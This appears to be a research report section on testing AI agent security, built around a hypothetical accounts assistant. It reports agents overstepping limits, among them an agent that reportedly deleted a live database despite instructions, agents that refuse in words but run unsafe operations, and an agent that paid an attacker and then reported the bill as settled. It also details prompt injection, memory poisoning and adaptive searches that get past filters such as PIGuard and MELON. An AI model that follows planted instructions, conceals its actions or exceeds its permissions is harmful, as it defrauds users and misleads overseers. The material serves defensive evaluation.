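The table below groups attacks into twelve classes that a builder could test separately. Most of the benchmarks in the table come from a survey by Li, Fung and colleagues, which covers 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour published from 2023 to early 2026.

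| Attack class | Harmless example | Part of the runtime under test | Public benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | The bookkeeper asks for a forged invoice | Trained behaviour, input filter | AgentHarm, HarmBench |
| Instruction planted in a document or tool output | A supplier's email contains an order addressed to the assistant | Input filter, data-flow rules | AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentDyn |
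| Instruction in an image or on a screen | A scanned invoice carries a line meant for an AI | Image reading, screen control | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and MobileSafetyBench, for screens |
| Poisoned memory | The assistant saves a false note and relies on it next month | Writing to and reading from memory | MINJA, AgentPoison, AgentLAB |
| Poisoned reference documents | A false payment policy enters the firm's document search | Retrieval | PoisonedRAG, SafeRAG |
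| Compromised tool | An updated supplier-lookup tool returns the wrong account | Tool installation and permissions | MCP-SafetyBench |
| Message from a compromised agent | A purchasing agent falsely reports that an order has approval | Checks on messages between agents | BAD-ACTS, TAMAS |
| Pressure over many turns | A run of harmless-looking emails shifts what counts as normal | Limits that apply to a whole run | AgentLAB |
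| Concealed action | The assistant makes two payments and reports one | Report to the user, log | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
| Risky request phrased as routine engineering | A "test" changes a system setting along the way | Trained behaviour, sandbox | None found |
| Overloaded guardrail | A document takes so long to check that the filter times out | Time limits and fallback rules | None found |
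| Guardrail turned against legitimate work | Suspicious-looking text in a real invoice thread makes the filter discard it | Filter threshold, human review | None found for guardrails; SafeRAG has a denial-of-service attack on document search |

### What the standard taxonomies list

A benchmark builder can take attack classes from existing sources instead of inventing them. The best-known sources are a US government taxonomy, a community top-ten list and a catalogue of attack techniques, and they organise the subject quite differently.

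*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy, which sorts attacks on generative AI mainly by what the attacker wants to violate: availability, integrity, privacy or the developer's restrictions on use. Supply-chain attacks form a further group. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy, because an email with planted instructions could make an assistant freeze, give corrupted answers or leak its data. The section on agents is only two paragraphs long and describes research on their security as being in its early stages.

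OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, has published one for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten categories: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. It illustrates six of them with a named incident.

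MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, which describes attacks in finer detail by tactic (why an attacker does something, for example to keep access to a system) and technique (how). MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* gives ATLAS's definition of tampering with a tool that the agent already uses. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers a different technique, in which the attacker leaves the tool intact but plants false or malicious documents where the tool will fetch them.

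The same event can therefore get three quite different labels.

| Event at the building firm | NIST | OWASP | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false document enters the firm's search index | Knowledge base poisoning, under indirect injection | Memory and context poisoning | Tool data poisoning |
| An attacker alters the supplier-lookup tool | Supply-chain attack, though the named types are data and model poisoning | Agentic supply-chain vulnerability | Tool poisoning |
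| A planted email makes the assistant send price lists to a rival | Privacy compromise | Goal hijack, tool misuse | Exfiltration through tool invocation |
| The assistant deletes supplier records with no attacker involved | Outside the scope | Rogue agent | Outside the scope |

The sources disagree most on the last row. NIST explicitly leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and ATLAS is a catalogue of what adversaries do. OWASP's example of a rogue agent is a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 without any attacker. A firm that took its tests only from NIST or ATLAS would have no reason to test for this kind of failure.

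None of the taxonomies covers every known threat. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to agents. OWASP's agentic framework came first, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats but strong guidance on only 14.5%. ATLAS gave at least moderate guidance on 52.8%.

Filling those gaps would still not produce a list of every possible attack. In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. Even a technique graded "feasible" must have worked in a research or academic setting. ATLAS had 66 techniques at that point, and Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* puts the number at 101 in August 2026. A benchmark that covered the whole catalogue in September 2025 would have covered at most about two thirds of it eleven months later. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE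 ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases to keep up.

Broad categories last longer, but they are less useful to a test builder. Next year's attacks will almost certainly fit under "integrity violation", but a builder can't tell from that label what to put in the email. Narrow categories are more helpful for this, but they leave more out. Kumar and colleagues sorted incidents that had already happened or been demonstrated into seven named routes of attack or failure, and 113 incidents still ended up under "other".

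### Where coverage is thin

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on open agentic systems, finds that benchmarks concentrate on the boundary between outside content and the agent, where planted emails arrive. Other areas now have benchmarks too, but they tend to test in similar ways. Li, Fung and colleagues count nine benchmarks for multi-agent risks and seven for memory. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in sandboxes with a restricted set of tools.

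An attacker can poison an agent's memory without having access to it. In the MINJA experiments, the attacker only sent ordinary queries, and the agent saved the harmful records itself. Li, Fung and colleagues report that the injection worked 98.2% of the time and the resulting attack 76.8% of the time. BackdoorAgent, from 2026, plants hidden triggers in memory, and these persisted in about 78% of cases. Benchmarks that reset the whole agent after each task cannot detect such attacks, because the harm comes in a later session. *Clawed and Dangerous* reports that none of the defences it compared protects the integrity of memory.

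Memory can also fail without an attacker. When a long conversation fills the model's context, the runtime may replace older parts with a summary that leaves out an instruction such as "ask before paying". Li, Fung and colleagues found no benchmark for this failure, although it has already caused destructive actions in real use. An outsider who can send very long emails could presumably make the failure more likely.

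In systems with several agents, one compromised agent can mislead the rest. In the BAD-ACTS benchmark, a compromised agent got others to carry out harmful actions in 3% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the set-up. Larger models were often more vulnerable. None of the nine multi-agent benchmarks tests how a failure spreads from agent to agent in a production system. NIST's taxonomy describes a malicious email that makes each assistant that reads it send similar emails to the user's contacts. To measure how far such an email spreads, a benchmark has to follow the attack beyond the first assistant.

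At least one benchmark, MCP-SafetyBench, is dedicated to tool supply chains. It tests 20 types of attack on systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Attacks on the host, the application that runs the agent, succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. A supply-chain test should also change a tool partway through, because a test with a fixed toolset cannot catch a plug-in that behaves well while the firm vets it and turns malicious after an update.

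AgentLAB (2026) is the main benchmark for attacks that apply slow pressure over many turns, with 644 cases in 28 environments. Some of its attacks gradually shift the agent's objective, and others poison its memory. On average, about 70% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Newer models may do better, but single-message benchmarks can't test this.

Concealment from the user has received little attention outside the Arena, which counts most attacks as successful only if they are concealed. In the accounts office, concealment may determine whether anyone discovers the theft in time to recall the money. Benchmarks should measure it separately because the firm needs to know both how often the assistant pays a fraudster and how often the assistant's report would lead the bookkeeper to notice.

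The last of these areas is agents that write and run code. In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested unsafe operations that agents refuse when asked directly. They presented them as part of ordinary testing or debugging work, then inspected the system to see what had happened. The agents carried out the operation in 73.61% of cases that began from risky code and 53.93% of those that began from a written description.

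Refusal rates in the same experiments were 44.36% for code and 28.02% for text. For code, the rates of refusal and unsafe execution add up to about 118%. If both rates cover the same cases, at least 18% of cases included both a refusal and an unsafe execution. The abstract's figures don't show whether the agent refused one attempt and carried out another, or refused in words while acting anyway. In either case, a judge that stopped at the first refusal would have missed the unsafe execution.

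### Attacks on the guardrail

A guardrail is software, and often a language model, so attackers can target it directly. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks that exhaust a guardrail's computing budget. In one experiment, harmless agents on the same system lost 23.3% of their throughput, and the guardrail eventually let through malicious content it would normally block.

Many benchmarks never test what the runtime does when a guardrail fails to return a verdict. If the filter on the accounts assistant times out, the runtime can either go ahead without a verdict or stop. An attacker can overload the filter to get past it if the runtime goes ahead, or to hold up the firm's payments if it stops. A test should therefore cut off the guardrail partway through a check and record whether the runtime continues.

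An attacker who only wants to cause trouble can also try to make the guardrail block legitimate content. Someone with access to the timber supplier's email thread could add text that resembles an attack, so that the guardrail discards the genuine invoice. NIST's taxonomy includes a related attack on the model itself, in which the attacker plants text saying that the model isn't allowed to use one of its tools.

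The usual metrics handle these cases badly. If the attacker wants the supplier to go unpaid and the assistant freezes, the attack has succeeded, but a benchmark that counts only forbidden actions will record an attack success rate of 0% and a small loss of utility. The builder should define non-payment as the attacker's goal for these tests and score it like any other goal.

### Testing the assembled system

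Benchmarks often test a model with a minimal runtime around it, because that makes models easy to compare. The resulting score can overstate the risk, because a permission rule in the full runtime may block a theft that the model attempts. It can also understate the risk, because it leaves out how the system's parts are connected.

Li, Fung and colleagues describe how SafeAgents ran existing safety benchmarks on agents arranged in different ways. On the coding benchmark RedCode, the attack success rate was 62.5% for a single agent and 83.7% when a central agent assigned work to others. The single-agent score would therefore have understated the attack success rate for the larger system.

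A benchmark also tests too little of a system if it checks only the final output. AgentLeak measures how systems with several agents leak private data, including through internal messages, shared memory and tool arguments. Auditing only the final outputs missed 41.7% of the violations. Some failures also have little to do with the model. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 agent frameworks, and testing the model alone would not run any of the framework code.

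Human approval can fail in the same way. Suppose the assistant writes a short summary of each large payment for the financial controller. If a planted email affects the summary, the controller may approve a payment to a fraudster because it appears on the screen as a routine bill. The model made an error, but the loss also depends on what the screen shows and whether the controller can see the account number. A test has to include the screen to detect this failure.

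A taxonomy built around one component tends to leave out the attacks that component can't detect. The guardrail in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) examines one turn at a time, and its taxonomy covers six of OWASP's ten agentic categories. The omitted categories include supply chain integrity and threats that spread between agents, neither of which a single turn can reveal. A benchmark based on that taxonomy might test the guardrail fairly, but a system could score perfectly on it without being tested on the other four categories.

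### Working back from the losses

Unlike a taxonomy, which starts from what attackers do, a hazard analysis starts from the losses the firm considers unacceptable and works back to the ways they could happen. This suits a safety-critical system well because the list of these losses is usually short and the firm already knows most of it, whereas nobody can list all the attacks.

For the building firm, the worst loss is money in a fraudster's account. Money can leave only through a call to the payment tool, so the analyst starts with that call and asks how its account number could be wrong. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) describe paying a bill as a chain of calls: retrieve the bill, extract the details, verify the account, start the transfer and confirm it. The analyst works back along this chain. Verification could compare the number with a false record,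 or depend on a lookup tool that an attacker has altered. At extraction, the assistant could copy the number from a planted message or rely on a poisoned note.

Dehghantanha draws such routes as a graph. Each arrow lists the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs, and a defence can break the route at an arrow. The benchmark's builder can use the graph to choose which controls to test. If every route to a wrong payment passes through account verification, that control deserves more tests than a filter on only some of the routes.

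| Loss | Last step before it | Routes back to the attacker | Classes to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster receives money | Payment call with the wrong account | Email or scan, saved note, altered lookup tool | Planted instruction, image, memory, compromised tool |
| A supplier's stored account changes | Edit to the database | Fake notice of new details, gradual persuasion, "maintenance" request | Planted instruction, many turns, routine engineering |
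| Prices or credentials leave the firm | Outgoing email or tool call | Planted request to forward, tool that copies its inputs | Planted instruction, compromised tool |
| A genuine supplier goes unpaid | No payment by the due date | Filter discards the invoice or times out | Both attacks on the guardrail |
| Nobody notices in time to recall a payment | Misleading report or approval request | Planted text shapes the summary | Concealed action |

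The firm can also use the analysis to justify leaving out some classes of attack. If the accounts assistant doesn't communicate with other agents, the firm can skip attacks that arrive in messages from compromised agents until that changes. It still needs to test image-based attacks if suppliers send scanned invoices. A standard benchmark is built without this information about the firm.

An analyst using this method can overlook a route, just as the writer of a taxonomy can overlook a technique. Records of real incidents are a good check on both. The Agent Incident Registry separates what attackers or agents have done from what researchers have shown to be possible.

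| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues warn that these figures are not failure rates, because they depend on who publishes and nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources also give no information about how any safety control performed. The researchers' employer sells agent-security products, which is a reason for some caution about what they chose to collect. But the 87 harmful failures without an attacker show that attack-only benchmarks leave out a kind of failure that does occur.

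A benchmark builder can turn an incident into a test case by keeping its mechanism and changing the details. In the Replit case, the agent reportedly deleted the database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to touch anything. A version for the accounts assistant could freeze payments during an audit, then give the assistant a task that would be easiest to finish by paying someone, with no planted text. A different test could be based on the fake invoices sent to financial controllers in October 2026. It would pair an invoice that looks plausible to the human reader with a hidden instruction for the assistant.

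Comparing several incidents can show which attacks a benchmark should concentrate on. Sundar (2026) reports in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that MITRE used ATLAS to map incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts with little supervision. MITRE was looking for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. These are worth testing because a control that holds against one can stop several attacks.

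### Breadth against depth

A firm with a fixed budget can't test every class of attack thoroughly, and published claims of coverage often don't show how it chose among them. Many coverage tables mark a class with one test the same way as a class with two hundred. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that its test suite represents 11 of 25 OWASP threat categories, and states that "represented" means at least one attack in the category, not every variant.

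Suppose the building firm can do 600 runs and has all twelve classes to consider. The chance that at least one attack succeeds grows with the number of runs, as it does for the fraudster who sends twenty emails. The table compares three ways to allocate the runs, for a class with a serious weakness (20% of attacks succeed) and a class with a subtle one (2% succeed).

| Plan | Runs per tested class | Chance of exposing a 20% weakness | Chance of exposing a 2% weakness | Classes never tested |
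|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve classes equally | 50 | Over 99.9% | 64% | 0 |
| Three classes only | 200 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 9 |
| Twelve classes briefly, then three in depth | 20, or 140 for the three | 99%, or over 99.9% | 33%, or 94% | 0 |

Twenty runs will almost always find a large hole, so it's hard to justify leaving out any relevant class. Subtle weaknesses take many more runs to find, and the hazard analysis shows which classes deserve them. For the accounts assistant, those are probably planted instructions, poisoned memory and compromised tools, since all three can lead to a transfer that the bank can't reverse. If each attempt has a 2% chance of causing a theft, a fraudster who can send emails all year is likely to succeed before long. The same rate matters less for an attack that only leaves an invoice unpaid, because a phone call can fix that.

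The calculation assumes that each run gives new information. Two hundred rewordings of one trick mostly measure how the assistant handles that trick, so the runs in a class need to include different strategies. Brief tests can also change how many runs each class should get. If two of the first twenty attacks on the guardrail succeed, the firm should move runs to that class even though the original analysis gave it a low priority.

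Kumar and colleagues suggest that evaluators report both the mechanisms their tests represent and the ones they miss. For this firm, that would mean publishing the number of runs and distinct strategies in each of the twelve classes, including the zeros.

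## Do defences that pass fixed tests withstand attackers who adapt?

Defences that work by recognising attack text mostly fail against attackers who adapt. Researchers have repeatedly tested defences with attack success rates (ASRs) near zero on a fixed set of attacks and measured rates many times higher once an attacker could revise the attacks. Defences that limit what an agent may do have held up better in the few adaptive tests that included them. How much the ASR rises depends on the model, what the attacker can see and how many attempts the attacker gets. A firm choosing a filter for its accounts assistant therefore needs to know these conditions as well as whether somebody has broken the filter.

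### The precedent from image classifiers

The same thing happened earlier with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier labels it wrongly. Attackers usually make one by computing a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, then changing the pixels slightly in that direction and repeating the process.

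Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a step that has no gradient. The standard attack uses the gradient to choose how to change an image, so it failed, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the randomness and replaced the step that had no gradient with a smooth approximation. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits on image changes that the defences' designers had set.

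One of the broken defences re-encodes each pixel as a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks generated during training, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone in the same study. The designers had trained the model against a weak attack, and it resisted few others. Another team randomly resized and padded each image, and dismissed an attack that accounts for many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used such an attack to cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

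By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked 13 from leading conferences and broke them all in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried, but no single strategy worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They also warned against dismissing the underlying techniques, because they had shown only that the tests were too weak.

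Adversarial training is still one of the few methods to have survived both rounds, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes its limits.

That 2026 paper reports that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against other kinds of attack. Other defences come with mathematical guarantees, but these usually cover only changes so small that a person would miss even larger ones.

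### Twelve language-model defences, four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues repeated the exercise on language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

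All the attackers follow the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring it and using the most promising attempts so far to propose the next. They differ in who or what proposes the attacks.

- The gradient attacker adjusts the attack text using the model's internal calculations. Nasr and colleagues found this unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that writes an attack, sees the defended system's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions on each sample, training adjusts the attacker towards whatever scored well. It also receives the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence.
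- The search attacker keeps a pool of candidates. One language model rewrites them, another grades the results from 1 to 10, and the search stops after 800 queries to the target.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

| Family | Defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: mark outside text, repeat the user's request or add a protective prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | ASR of 95% or more |
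| | RPO | 96% (gradient), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Training: teach the model to resist example attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering: screen text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge: run a hidden check on the input | Data Sentinel | Model does the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
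| | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to disregard instructions in retrieved data, shows the contrast most clearly. Its designers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attacker reached 96%.

The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as caused by planted text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without details of this check. When given those details, it found instructions that take effect only in the original run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

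Nasr and colleagues caution that these rates may not be comparable across defences, because they tested each defence on the benchmarks its designers had used and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand because the reinforcement-learning attacker had sometimes raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. On AgentDojo they used 80 cases and left out the banking suite, the one closest to the accounts assistant, because they considered it relatively unrealistic for today's agents.

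A fairer comparison sets each defence beside the same model with no defence, under the same search. These are the AgentDojo results for two of the models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries to first success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
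| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, so any defence added to the model would have passed that test. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard lowered the adaptive success rate by much, and the agent completed about half as many legitimate tasks with it. The paper concludes that prompting defences add no robustness, but this doesn't fully fit the result for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, where the adaptive rate was 47% rather than 75%. That difference may be noise, because results varied a lot between runs of the search.

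People and the automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison favoured people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario that the search tried once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Automated attacks have improved since Tramèr and colleagues ruled them out, and are now roughly as good as one committed participant. But a developer who relies on them alone will miss attacks that a large group of people would find.

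The study left out CaMeL, Tool Filter and similar structural defences, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside data. Attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, so testing them there would have shown little. The study's results on the 12 broken defences are therefore almost no evidence of how well structural defences withstand attack.

### AutoDojo's cheaper attacker

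*AutoDojo* tests ten defences, four of them structural, and gives the attacker far less information. The attacker is iterative-adaptive, meaning that it revises its attacks in response to results. It is not defence-adaptive, because it isn't told which defence it faces and knows only the broad types of defence in the public literature. The procedure is repeated for each combination of a place to plant text and an attacker's goal.

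1. The program tries some existing attacks on the defended agent and ranks them by score.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the five best candidates and their scores. It diagnoses why some worked better than others and what type of defence is probably active.
3. The model writes one new candidate. It can revise a leading attack, combine two, or switch strategy if recent changes haven't helped.
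4. The program plants the new text and runs the agent on the user tasks that lead it to read that text. The attacker learns only how many runs succeeded.
5. The candidate joins the ranking and the cycle repeats. After six rounds, the program returns the best new text.

A candidate's score is the number of successful runs. The runs cover many tasks because a real attacker plants one text without knowing what the user will ask for. For example, a fraudster who sends an invoice can't choose whether the bookkeeper will ask the AI to "pay this" or "summarise today's post".

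The main tests used five models and 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which had the largest changes.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder before each tool result | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
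| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard's rise in attack success rate from 0.0% to 28.0% is the most extreme result. On the other four models, its attack success rate under adaptive attack was between 0.8% and 10.5%. With no defence, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 1.8% of cases, so any filter would have few to prevent.

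The adaptive attacker gained little or nothing against Progent, ROPE and CaMeL, which restrict the agent's tool calls or where their arguments may come from. DRIFT also restricts actions, but it relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and the ASR against it more than doubled. CaMeL had the best security but the worst utility. *AutoDojo* and ROPE share some authors, so a test by an unrelated group would be stronger evidence for ROPE. Progent reduced utility only modestly on AgentDojo's tasks, but on AgentDyn, where agents have to revise their plans, both tested models completed less than 7% of tasks with it.

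In several rows the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. The benchmark's rules don't let the attacker return a starting attack unchanged, because the researchers wanted to measure what the new text adds. A blunt command can work better than a subtle one against a weak defence. A real attacker would use whichever worked, so the higher of the two figures is the safer estimate.

The attack doesn't need a long search. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, two rounds gave an ASR of 26.0%, and twelve rounds raised it only to 30.8%. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller DeepSeek-v4-Flash still gave 26.2%.

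### Requests that leave the action open

*AutoDojo* also groups the tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. In a fully specified request, the user states the action and all its details, such as a new postal address. In a parameter-open request, the user states the action but the agent has to read some details elsewhere, as when the user asks it to pay the bill in a file. In an action-open request, such as "do everything on my to-do list", the outside content also determines the action.

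Action-open requests were the most vulnerable even before the attack was adapted. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases, 63.9% of parameter-open cases and 43.3% of fully specified ones. PIGuard reduced all three rates to zero. The adaptive attack, however, succeeded against PIGuard in 54.2% of action-open cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones. Against the structural defences Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, its success rate was at most 11% in every group.

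Filters work poorly when the agent expects to find its next job in a document, because an attacker can disguise a theft as an ordinary entry that doesn't look like an instruction. Parameter-open tasks have a milder form of the same problem. In one banking case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and PIGuard removed most of the fixed attack. The adaptive version was written as a normal billing notice with a new payee account. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled.

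This is ordinary invoice fraud, and it would work the same way on the building firm's assistant. A filter that looks for text addressed to an AI would miss a well-made fake invoice, which contains no such text. The data-flow rule that checks account numbers against the supplier database would stop the payment whatever the invoice contained.

The action-open result comes from only 24 cases, built from four user tasks. AgentDyn adds 114 cases from 12 tasks, and the same pattern appears in its GitHub and shopping suites but not in its daily-life suite. There, the agent tended to follow similar steps whatever the user had asked, so it encountered the planted text about equally often.

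### Two further comparisons

A model trained to resist attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks, then measured them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11%, and the strongest new one had an ASR of 81%.

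This result is especially useful because the attacks worked on held-back tasks, which weren't used to develop them. Attacks optimised separately for each case may exploit details of that case. These attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular firm.

CAISI also repeated attacks for five goals 25 times each, and the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The observed 80% suggests that attacks consistently failed for some goals and succeeded almost at once for others. A calculation based on one average rate can therefore overstate how much repetition helps an attacker.

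*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences around Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. For each defence, it took the highest attack success rate under each type of attack. The mean of these rates across the seven defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. For the defence PIGuard, the rate rose from 5.7% to 50%.

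Those figures exaggerate the effect of adaptation. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, which the researchers had chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. Even with no defence, the attack success rate rose from 46.2% to 57.5%. With Prompt Sandwiching it rose by only two points, less than with no defence. With PIGuard it rose by 44 points, which is too much for the choice of cases to explain. Averaged over six adaptive attacks, the success rate was 33.8% with PIGuard and 32.1% with no defence.

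The same paper proposes a defence called RETA, which trains the model to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request. None of the six attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against it. The highest rate on Qwen3-4B was 7.5%, or three of 40 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. RETA's designers also ran the tests themselves and limited the search to 200 queries. Their version of the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded 25% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with 96% in the original study. The query limit may not be the main reason for that gap, because the models and cases also differed, but outsiders who are trying hard to break RETA still need to test it.

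### Are these attackers realistic?

A defender can reasonably object that no real fraudster has the advantages attackers had in these tests. The search attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* saw the filters' confidence scores, and contestants watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. An outsider who emails the building firm sees neither, and hundreds of strange invoices would attract attention.

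Adaptive attackers can succeed without privileged access to a defence. *AutoDojo*'s attacker sees only its successes and still got past PIGuard. When the researchers added the filter's scores and the reasons for each failure, its ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, apparently because the model focused on evading the filter and wrote text that steered the agent less effectively. This comparison covers only one filter and one model, but it gives no sign that privileged feedback explains the attacker's success. Contestants also succeeded without knowing which model they faced or whether a defence was present.

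The assumption that attackers can at least tell whether an attack worked suits theft and data leaks much better than sabotage. A thief can count the payments that arrive, but someone trying to delete a firm's records may never learn whether they succeeded.

Attackers can also easily learn about a defence when it is a product. Anyone can download PromptGuard or Protect AI's detector and rent access to a commercial model. A fraudster can therefore make most of the failed attempts on a private copy, where the firm cannot log them. But the copy has to be good, since attacks in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena rarely carried over from weak models to strong ones.

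It is harder to settle how much time and computing power to allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume plenty of both, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day doesn't offer real computational security. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is convincing when the attacker works on a private copy, but less convincing when each attempt goes through a live system with rate limits and staff who may notice, because needing ten times as many attempts could lead to discovery.

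So "this defence can be broken" and "attackers will break it at this cost" are different claims and need different evidence. One success proves the first. For the second, suppose that an attack costs D to develop, that the attacker sends it to m firms at a cost of c each, and that it has a chance p of stealing V from each firm. The attack pays if

m × (p × V − c) > D

In an invented example, an attack costs £5,000 to develop and £1 to send to each firm, and has a 5% chance of stealing a £4,200 payment. The expected profit is £209 per firm before development costs, so the attack loses money against one firm but makes money against 24. If a better defence cuts the chance of success to 0.5%, the attacker needs more than 250 targets to make a profit. That is an improvement, but it protects a firm less if thousands of others use the same model and filter.

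Adaptive tests help to estimate D and p, though none of these studies measures them for a particular firm. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the median number of queries needed for a first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded. Each round of *AutoDojo* runs the new text on many tasks, so six rounds in the banking suite, which has 16 user tasks, could mean up to 96 runs for one goal. Human attackers could also need many attempts. In the contest against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any of the six models.

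CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants in the Arena found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models, but the number of successes differed sharply between models. A simple verdict of "broken" leaves out that some models would take an attacker far more effort to break than others.

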